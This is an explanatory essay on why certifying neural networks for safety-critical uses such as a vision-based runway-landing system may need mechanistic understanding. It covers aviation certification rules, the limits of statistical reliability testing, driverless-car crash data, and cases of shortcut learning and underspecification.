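# Why engineers of safety-critical systems may need to understand trained neural networks, not only measure their reliability

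## Certification and what a trained network changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as a flight-control computer or an infusion pump. Its maker usually has to persuade a regulator that it is safe enough before it enters service, and engineers have spent decades settling what evidence should count. Neural networks fit the resulting rules badly because their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Some engineers and philosophers conclude that someone must find out how a trained network produces its outputs before lives depend on it. Others hold that a long record of reliable service, or proofs and safeguards around the network, can be enough without that knowledge.

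A vision-based landing system illustrates the dispute. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network that takes one camera image of the runway and returns the positions of its four corners in the image. Because the runway's true dimensions are known, a computer can calculate the aircraft's position from these four points. The images are taken from several kilometres away, where the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. At that range, an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight.

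### The certifier's question and the figure of 10⁻⁹

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes every form of certification as the scrutiny of an argument. The maker claims that the system is safe, offers evidence, and must show that the evidence supports the claim in all operating circumstances, including when parts of the system break. The written argument is called a safety case. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, add that a well-built case also states its assumptions and its context, meaning the intended use and the environment. For a learned component (a part whose behaviour comes from training), the context includes the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the authority has approved the system to work, such as a list of named runways, in daylight, above some minimum visibility. Writing a safety case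 does not by itself guarantee safety. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, a review cited by Rushby found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, grades each possible failure condition by its severity and sets a maximum failure rate for it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this rate as the number of times engineers predict the condition will occur over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

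| Failure condition | Effect | Ceiling per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The row that applies when the network misplaces a runway corner depends on the rest of the aircraft. A pilot who can see the runway clearly can disregard bad guidance, but an autopilot that lands in fog using only the network's output may fly into the ground.

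The figure of 10⁻⁹, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's own systems. This left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Analysing every hazard and adding up the results was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby derives the same figure from a fleet's lifetime flying hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If none of 100 catastrophic conditions is to occur in that time, each can have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure is still used, although modern types run to thousands of aircraft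 with longer lives than these assumptions allow for.

The FAA treats the probability ceiling as an aid to judgement. Meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. So the ceiling applies to an event at the level of the aircraft, which designers normally keep rare by ensuring that several independent things would have to go wrong together. The ceiling suits mechanical wear better than programming mistakes, because engineers can record the rate at which pumps wear out, while a program with a mistake in it goes wrong whenever the triggering input arrives. The FAA classes such a mistake as an error, not a failure, and expects the maker to deal with it through development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation.

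### How conventional airborne software earns approval

Exhaustive tests and direct inspection can find the errors in simple equipment, but the FAA concedes that exhaustive testing of complex equipment may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. For software, the main substitute for exhaustive testing is DO-178C, an industry guideline that regulators recognised in 2013. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (none), and sets more objectives for the higher levels. Rushby counts 28 objectives at Level D and 66 at Level A in DO-178B, which DO-178C modestly updated. People outside the development team must carry out some of these objectives.

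The process begins with written requirements. Suppose programmers had to build the runway finder by hand. A high-level requirement might read "locate each corner to within two pixels". Low-level requirements would add enough detail to program from, such as "discard any straight edge shorter than twelve pixels". The code would then implement them, in this case with a line that compares a length with the number twelve. Links run from each requirement down to the code that implements it, and back up. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* states that all source code must trace to a low-level requirement, and so on up to the requirements for the whole system. Reviewers read every layer. One of them might ask whether twelve pixels is sensible when the whole runway is only ten pixels wide, and so catch a fatal mistake before anybody ran a test.

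Engineers then derive tests from the requirements. At Level A the tests must also satisfy modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means they must show that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome. If the code accepts an edge only when it is long enough and bright enough, three tests are enough: one in which both conditions hold, one in which only the length fails, and one in which only the brightness fails. Rushby points out that MC/DC makes testing thorough and also helps to check the requirements against the code. Because the tests come from the requirements but coverage is measured on the code, a gap in coverage can mean that the requirements are less detailed than the code. It can also mean that some code serves no requirement and can never run as intended, though such code has in the past turned out to be reachable.

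Testing under DO-178C therefore compares two human-readable descriptions of the program, and does not count failures to estimate a rate. Rushby finds this puzzling because the ceilings are failure rates while the objectives all concern correctness, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should justify a claim to fewer failures per hour. The safety record is nevertheless good. Valentin and colleagues put fatal accident rates, across some forty million commercial flights a year, within one to two orders of magnitude of the 10⁻⁹ target, and they credit a history of specifying and understanding every step of each component. Rushby thinks the guideline's prescriptions are sound, but that the industry's safety culture, long experience and slow pace of change may deserve part of the credit. The accident record supports the combination of these factors, but it cannot show how much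 understanding contributed.

### Where training breaks the chain

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, come from training. The runway network cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches and turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers. Many layers of arithmetic then revise each list using information from the other patches. For each runway corner, the network scores every patch, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and returns the average of the patch centres weighted by those shares. In training, a program repeatedly runs the network on images with known corners, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Engineers keep some images, called held-out test data, out of training and measure the error on them afterwards. All the images for the runway network came from two simulators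 and two sources of satellite pictures.

The high-level requirement, "within two pixels", means the same for a learned component as for a programmed one, but the layers beneath it are missing. No low-level requirement mentions edges or lengths, so the training images have to serve as one. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, object that a training set is a poor substitute for a specification because it is a finite list of cases that may not even be representative, whereas a specification covers a potentially infinite set. For some tasks the high-level requirement is missing too, because nobody can fully write down what a pedestrian looks like in an image. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between training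 examples will receive a response between their labels.

Engineers also can't readily trace requirements to parts of a trained network. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) attribute this to the layered transformation of long lists of numbers, which has no obvious unit to connect with a requirement. Whoever chose the twelve in the hand-written program can defend it, but nobody chose any particular weight, and its effect depends on a great many others. This also makes review harder. Salay and Czarnecki observe that a person reading through a readable pedestrian detector could spot bad logic even without a specification, because everyone is an expert on what pedestrians look like. That expertise doesn't help a reviewer who has only a table of weights.

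Coverage of the code's structure also loses its meaning. Cheng and colleagues consider two kinds of artificial neuron. If each neuron applies a smooth function such as the arctangent, the program has no branches and a single test achieves full MC/DC. If each neuron instead leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, every neuron is a branch, and n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which Cheng and colleagues call intractable. This somewhat overstates the problem, because MC/DC requires each branch to go both ways, not every combination of branches, and a moderate set of images might be enough for that. Even then, full coverage would mean little. An untested branch in ordinary code leads an engineer back to a requirement or shows that there isn't one, but no neuron was written to meet a particular requirement in the first place.

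Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how many of the software methods in ISO 26262, the automotive safety standard, still apply when a program lacks a specification or a readable implementation. They judged whether each method could still be used and weighted it by how strongly the standard recommends it. With a specification but no readable implementation, 26 per cent of the verification methods remain, against 97 per cent of the testing methods. With a readable implementation but no specification, about half of each remain. The scores rest on yes-or-no judgements by two researchers and count recommendations, not accidents prevented, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the imbalance between verification and testing is informative. An unreadable program leaves testing almost intact and removes most of what engineers do besides testing. Valentin and colleagues report that,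 in practice, assurance of a neural network often shrinks to an evaluation on held-out data, the kind of evidence already judged insufficient on its own in aviation.

### Measuring, explaining an output, understanding the mechanism

People who demand that a network be "explainable" often fail to distinguish between measuring its reliability, explaining a single output, and understanding its mechanism. An engineer who measures the runway network's reliability runs it on thousands of images and reports how often the error exceeds two pixels. An engineer who explains an output shows which pixels in one image influenced the answer, perhaps with a heat map highlighting the near end of the runway. Understanding the mechanism means knowing which internal features the network computes, such as edges or painted markings, and how it combines them into a position. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability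 seek this understanding, and they test their findings by intervening on the features and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) illustrates the difference between measuring a network's reliability and understanding it with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had given no warning. An explanation of that single output would highlight the label as the influential part of the picture, but not show why it outweighed the fruit. Inside the network, researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other objects. A test with paper labels would have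 exposed the weakness just as well, but only once somebody had thought of running it, and in this case knowledge of the mechanism provides the idea of what to test.

Kästner and Crook also distinguish understanding from what computer scientists call global explanation. A global method summarises the whole network, for instance by plotting how the output changes on average as one input varies, but such a plot may not show how the network works inside. Their example of understanding comes from an image classifier named InceptionV1, in which researchers traced a group of curve-detecting neurons spanning five layers and about 50,000 parameters. The researchers described the group's method in a few sentences (simple filters build up lines, which build up curves), then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow that description. The new network responded to images much as the original did.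 Engineers would need an equally good account of the features a runway network uses to locate the corners.

### The argument in four steps

The case for understanding a network before certifying it combines these points. Each step invites its own objection.

1. The failure rate that a certifier demands is too low for any feasible amount of testing to demonstrate. Against this, the ceiling of 10⁻⁹ applies to a catastrophe at the level of the aircraft. If independent safeguards stand between the network and the accident, the network itself may need only a rate that tests can reach.
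2. Good test results may not carry over to operation, because real images can differ from test images and the network may rely on patterns that hold only in the data. A maker can reply by keeping the operational design domain narrow and drawing the tests from the same conditions as the flights.
3. Knowledge of the mechanism can fill the gap, since an engineer who knows what the network computes can foresee its behaviour on images that nobody tested. Sceptics doubt that such knowledge is available. Valentin and colleagues themselves call a full account of a deep network out of reach at present, and a partial account may be mistaken or may leave out the feature that causes the crash.
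4. Therefore a certifier needs that knowledge before approving the network. This does not follow from the earlier steps unless nothing else can fill the gap, and mathematical proofs, run-time monitors (separate checks that can reject an output in flight) and long service records are all candidates.

Kästner and Crook state the argument clearly in philosophical terms, though they start from the number of possible inputs rather than a failure rate. They argue that exhaustive testing is usually infeasible, so testing cannot rule out unpredictable failure on a new input, and that an account of how the network's parts work together is therefore a "necessary complementary strategy" alongside testing. They also limit this claim in ways that matter for certification. An account need not cover every parameter to be useful, it may be worth the effort only where the stakes are high, and in some applications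 the network's inner organisation may not be relevant at all. Their examples show that such an account can help an engineer anticipate failures. They support the claim that it is necessary mainly by citing the limits of testing, and they do not compare it with a proof about the runway network's outputs or with a monitor that checks whether its four corners could belong to a real runway.

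## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

The claim that no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate the failure rates certifiers require rests on a short calculation. Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each hour of testing resembles an hour of real use. The chance that it runs for t hours without a dangerous failure is then e^(−λt). To claim that the true rate is below λ, an engineer needs a failure-free run long enough that a system with a rate of λ or higher would probably have failed. For 95 per cent confidence, a system with rate λ must have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving the run. Solving e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λt = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the engineer needs about 3/λ hours without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, the engineer needs about 4.6/λ hours.

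| Claimed ceiling per hour | Hours needed with no failure | The same, in years on one unit | Hours needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 | 47,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 | 4.7 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 | 4.7 billion |

Thirty test units could supply the 30,000 hours in six weeks. Testing to the FAA's ceiling for catastrophic failures would take three billion hours, which is 300 times what Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft flies in its whole life. If that fleet retired without a failure, its record would support a claimed failure rate no lower than about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

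The last column allows for one failure during the test. The engineer must add the chance of exactly one failure, λt·e^(−λt), to the chance of none and solve e^(−λt)(1 + λt) = 0.05. This gives λt = 4.74, so allowing a single failure raises the requirement by more than half. This figure holds only if the engineer fixed the length of the test beforehand and does not repair the system. A system whose true failure rate equals the claimed ceiling will still fail the test 19 times out of 20. Its rate would have to be nearly thirty times lower than the ceiling to give it a 90% chance of passing the zero-failure test.

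### A million years on one unit

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer against a typical requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. This requirement implies an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so a tester running a single unit would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one. With 10,000 units running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

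A single failure would be too little evidence for a failure-rate claim. Suppose a tester wants to distinguish a system that averages 10¹⁰ hours between failures from one that averages 10⁹, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of rejecting the good one. If the tester stops at the first failure, the chance of accepting the bad system is better than even. Waiting for three failures reduces that chance to one or two per cent, but triples the expected test time for the good system, to 342 years on 10,000 units.

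Testers could shorten the work by feeding the software inputs faster than they would arrive in flight. At ten inputs per second, the requirement comes to a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, so the length of the test depends on how quickly a tester can run and check the inputs. Butler and Finelli doubted that faster inputs would help much, because real-time software tends to use the full capacity of its computer and the tester must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Computers have since become much faster, but checking the answers is still slow. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests of a small control algorithm at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One processor core could run about a million cases per second, but only 320 per second when it also checked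 the results.

For the runway network, three billion hours at ten images per second would mean about 10¹⁴ images, each labeled with the true positions of the runway's four corners. A simulator can supply these positions automatically, but the engineer would then be measuring the failure rate in the simulator rather than in real flight.

### Why removing bugs did not rescue the estimate

Developers fix each bug that testing uncovers, and the failure rate normally falls as they go. Statisticians developed reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the failures seen so far and extrapolate it to predict the failure rate of the repaired program. If the prediction were trustworthy, some months of debugging might replace the impossible life test.

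Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions. On a logarithmic scale the points lie roughly on a straight line, with each repair cutting the rate to about a quarter. If the line continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs before the predicted rate dropped below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Finding the last bug in each of the other five programs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The model predicts the failure rate after the latest repair, so it can't predict a tiny rate until testers have found a bug that is almost as rare. Even these figures assume that the line stays straight for eleven orders of magnitude below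 the last measurement.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that debugging slows down because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Faults that cause failures often tend to appear first, so those that remain are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times after 130. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each have caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

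A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers this the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, because the record before the last repair sets no limit on how much damage that repair did. He argues that the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free time since the repair. The 4.74/λ figure is therefore useful only if the maker can tolerate the failure and leave the system unchanged. After a repair, the count restarts at zero and the maker needs another 3/λ failure-free hours. A neural network is usually repaired by more training, which can change every weight, so there is even less reason to count the hours from before the repair.

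### What a clean record predicts

The 3/λ rule puts a ceiling on the failure rate, but an operator may prefer to know how long the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief in each possible value of λ (the prior) and revises it in the light of the evidence. They represent an observer with almost no prior knowledge by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, belief in λ follows the density t₀·e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over this density gives

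P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failure.

This is consistent with the 3/λ rule, because under the same prior the observer is 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, the same ceiling as before. Littlewood and Strigini concede that an observer this ignorant is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a system was built. So they also consider an engineer who, after 1,000 hours without failure, gives the system an even chance of lasting a million. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the engineer gave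 the system a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours before the test, and the test raised that by four percentage points. Almost all the confidence came from the prior, and whether anyone can justify such a prior is a separate question.

### Where counting failures is enough

Most safety requirements are far less strict than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA's ceiling for a major failure condition is 10⁻⁵ per hour. Demonstrating that rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred test units could run in about four months. If independent checks ensured that a misplaced runway corner could cause nothing worse than a major failure condition, testing the network statistically would be expensive but feasible.

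Protection systems are also easier to test, because they act only when something else has gone wrong. Their makers state a probability of failure on demand instead of an hourly rate. According to Littlewood, 99 per cent confidence that this probability is below 10⁻³ requires about 4,600 failure-free demands, and confidence that it is below 10⁻⁴ requires about 46,000. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year. A shutdown system that fails on one demand in 10,000 then causes a dangerous failure about once in 10,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. The test needs only about 46,000 demands, because the tester does not have to wait through the months between them.

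Engineers have carried out a test of this size on the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system has about 100,000 lines of code. The tests done during licensing were intensive but not representative of real demands, so assessors had to weigh them informally with other evidence. They agreed that the evidence supported 10⁻³ but not the original target of 10⁻⁴, and a re-examination of the plant's wider safety case showed that 10⁻³ was enough. Engineers did the statistical testing on the scale needed for 10⁻⁴ after licensing. Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, assessors were never to assume a figure better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. The plant therefore had to be designed to remain safe even if the software was only moderately reliable.

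The same reasoning applies to systems that receive inputs slowly but that a computer can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing to meet their requirement, while one with a single input per day needs 1.32 years. If a program has few enough possible inputs, engineers can test them all and need no statistics. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and Ashmore estimates that a modest 32-core computer could try them all within 24 hours. But the number of possible greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 120,000 digits, so nobody will test the runway network on every input.

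Image classifiers fit the per-demand approach in one respect, because each image is a separate trial with a right or wrong answer. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore expresses reliability as the probability that a network misclassifies an input drawn at random from the operational profile, the frequencies with which different inputs occur in real use. Several million correctly classified images could support a claimed error rate of 10⁻⁶ per image. But at ten images per second, that rate allows an error about every 28 hours, so the claim is useful only if the rest of the system can tolerate isolated errors.

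### Driverless cars: injuries and deaths

Driverless cars offer a large test of the statistical approach, because companies can put many of them on the road and compare them with human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, estimated how far the cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/λ rule, showing that driverless cars do better takes about 275 million miles without a death. Estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, because the relative uncertainty in a count is inversely proportional to its square root. When the report appeared, these distances seemed too long for companies to prove the cars safe by driving them before they went on sale.

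Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly RAND's smaller figure. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
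| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These data are informative about injuries. The rates imply roughly 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had just over 1,000, a difference far too large to be chance. For serious injuries they imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small count, but its 95 per cent confidence interval reaches only about nine. Police never hear of many minor human crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. It makes no such adjustment to the human figures for airbags and serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers. An independent comparison from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81 per cent fewer injury crashes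 per mile.

Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. At the 2016 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet no safer than they are would have about one chance in five of recording at most one death, and one in twenty of recording none. These odds are rough because city streets differ from the national average, but no plausible benchmark would make them decisive. As other evidence, Waymo cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The simulations and the large fall in serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, but neither measures the death rate.

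The record is also limited to surface streets, not freeways, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts have noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company mapped in advance. More importantly, the miles come from many software releases. Under Littlewood's conservative rule, each release would start again from zero, so only a fraction of the total would count toward the current one. Waymo replies that splitting up the miles would weaken the statistics, and that it judges each release through a separate safety case before deployment. It does not use the crash record to decide whether a release is safe enough. The record is therefore good evidence that the company's way of developing and approving software has produced safer driving than the human average, but weaker evidence about the current version.

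Driverless cars are approaching statistical proof because the human standard is moderate and the fleet is large, so their example doesn't transfer easily to aircraft. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, which is only a guess for city driving, Waymo's cars have run for about eleven million hours, and the death rate for human driving is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is nearly 300 times the maximum rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft.

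### Whether software has a failure rate at all

All these calculations assume that it makes sense to give software a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that in most cases it does not. Like the FAA, they separate programming mistakes from mechanical wear, and they object that the usual models assume each run has the same chance of success. They describe a program that runs correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run because a counter overflows. Another program mishandles leap days. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have worked for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and failed the next day.

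Littlewood had already answered the general point. He agrees that an input that makes a program fail once will make it fail every time, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive. This uncertainty about the environment makes the failures random in the only sense needed for the statistics. Butler and Finelli take the same view, though they are deeply pessimistic about measuring very low failure rates.

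The 3/λ rule still gives a true claim for the leap-day program. Its 35,040 clean hours support a claim of fewer than 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, and it fails once every four years, or about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The counter example works out the same way. A test on many copies, though, would mislead badly. A thousand copies running over the same four years would accumulate 35 million clean hours and seem to justify a rate 300 times lower than the true one, and then all thousand would fail on the same day. Daniels and Tudor make a related objection, that a million copies running for an hour are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. This is the strongest part of their case, because testers can show a low rate in a reasonable time only by running many copies.

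Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on better requirements, mathematical proof and the established development process. They report that in nearly thirty years no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed under DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. Where software contributed to accidents, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, it did what the requirements specified and the requirements were unsafe. Littlewood accepts that competent engineers have often judged a system safe well before operating experience confirmed it. But he argues that a good process is not enough to establish a particular failure rate for a new product, because products of the same process vary. Without a defensible failure rate for the software, analysts may also focus on the wrong risks. Ashmore describes a system in which software and a mechanical part back each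 other up, while a third part can cause a failure by itself. If analysts enter an absurdly low failure rate for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, the third part looks like the main danger. With a defensible rate of 10⁻², the software and mechanical part failing together may be the bigger risk, and the analysts would direct their effort there.

The alternative that Daniels and Tudor prefer is harder to apply to neural networks, because a trained network has no low-level requirements to review or prove. Dong and colleagues conclude that machine learning makes probabilistic claims unavoidable. The objection about counters does not apply to the runway network, which takes one image at a time and keeps no memory of earlier ones. Daniels and Tudor allow that a constant chance of success may be a fair assumption for some software without memory. But their objection about copies still applies in full.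 Every aircraft would carry the same weights, so if the network misreads a wet runway under a low sun, a thousand clean landings in dry weather would be almost no evidence of the fault, however many aircraft made them.

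## Why a good test record may not hold in operation

Engineers can use the 3/λ rule to infer reliability in operation from a count of test failures only under four assumptions, each of which a learned component can violate: the test inputs follow the operational profile, the trials are independent, the tester knows the right answer for each trial, and the version in service is the one that passed the test.

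### What a test score takes for granted

Tests are hard to match to the operational profile because the profile keeps changing. A driverless car tested only in July meets almost no school buses. An airport can repaint its runway, and an airline can fit a new camera. Conventional software faces the same changes, but a reviewer can check an unfamiliar case against the software's low-level requirements. The runway network has no such requirements, and its test score measures its performance on images from simulators and satellites, which is only indirect evidence of how it would perform on a real approach.

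Trials are not independent when they share a cause. A camera that takes ten images a second produces hundreds of nearly identical images on each approach. Suppose 10,000 test images come from 100 approaches and the network gets them all right. If the images were independent, this result would support a claim that the error rate is below 3 in 10,000. But conditions such as the weather and the state of the paint stay constant during an approach. For such conditions, the test contains only 100 trials and supports a claim no stronger than 3 in 100.

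The answers used to score a test usually come from people or a labelling program, and the network learned from the same source. If the program puts every runway corner three pixels too far to the left, a well-trained network will learn the offset. It will score perfectly on the held-out images because its output matches their labels, but it will miss the two-pixel requirement every time.

Engineers may also change a network after testing it and before using it in an aircraft. They may round its weights to fit a smaller computer, or train it further on new images, and either step produces a slightly different function. Even if the weights stay the same, someone may change a program that works alongside the network, and the two together can then behave in ways that neither did before.

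### One per cent, spread out or all at once

Suppose two neural networks that locate runway corners each misplace a corner in 100 of 10,000 test images, so both score 99 per cent. Network A's errors follow no pattern. Network B gets all 100 images taken in one rare kind of haze wrong and every other image right.

An engineer now adds a simple safeguard. The computer takes nine successive images and uses the median position of each corner, so at least five of the nine must be wrong before the result is. For network A the chance of this is about

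126 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸

where 126 is the number of ways to choose five images out of nine. For network B, haze makes all nine images wrong together. The safeguard does nothing, and one approach in a hundred gets false guidance, which is about 800,000 times as often as with network A.

Network B's score also depends on the weather. At an airport where the haze covers one approach in five, it fails on 20 per cent of images, while network A still fails on 1 per cent. If the haze affects only one approach in 100,000, a test set drawn from 100 approaches will almost certainly contain none of it, and network B will score 100 per cent. At that rate, a fleet that makes 1,000 landings a day will meet the haze about once every 100 days. An engineer who sorted the test images by weather would find the fault in minutes, provided the test set contained the haze and somebody had recorded it.

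### Fifty networks with the same score

Ordinary training can produce networks that score almost the same on a standard test but differ on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies had a mean accuracy of 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, mean accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, which implies a gap of roughly ten points between the best copy and the worst.

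D'Amour and colleagues call such a training procedure underspecified, because the data and the score do not determine which of many different networks it will produce. They found the same pattern in ten networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The ten performed almost equally on images from familiar types of camera, but their performance varied more on a type absent from training. A hospital would have had little basis in the test scores for choosing the network that would work best with the new type of camera.

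However, the differences between the classifiers were smaller than the drop in accuracy they shared. All 50 lost more than half their accuracy on pixelated images, so most of the drop came from a common weakness. Training several networks from different seeds and letting them vote would therefore help less than a designer might hope, since the networks would tend to fail together.

### Right for the wrong reason

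One reason a good test score may not carry over to operation is that the network has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but not in general. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented an example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network that could recognise the hospital could therefore predict the diagnosis fairly well without any evidence from the lungs.

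They measured performance by the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network gives 1. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave 0.861. The network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on held-out images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital, in Indiana. A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the images.

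These figures show that the shortcut was available, and a further experiment showed that the networks used it. Zech and colleagues resampled the data so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, and the resulting network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test images. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on held-out images from those hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. A developer who chose the network with the best test score would therefore have chosen the one that relied most on the shortcut. Zech and colleagues knew where the images came from and suspected the cause, so they were able to check it by altering the data, without examining the networks' internal features.

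The research behind the apple that CLIP mistook for a phone shows how knowing a network's internal features can help find failures. In the original experiment, reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* by Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), the label on the apple actually read "iPod". A tester who saw that result would naturally try other objects with other names written on them. But Goh and colleagues had also found a neuron that responds to pictures of piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. When they placed dollar signs over a picture of a dog, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. A tester working through a list of misleading names would probably have missed this case, because dollar signs do not name a piggy bank. Kästner and Crook point out that CLIP was not in use anywhere dangerous, and ask readers to imagine a network with the same weakness scanning for weapons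 at an airport.

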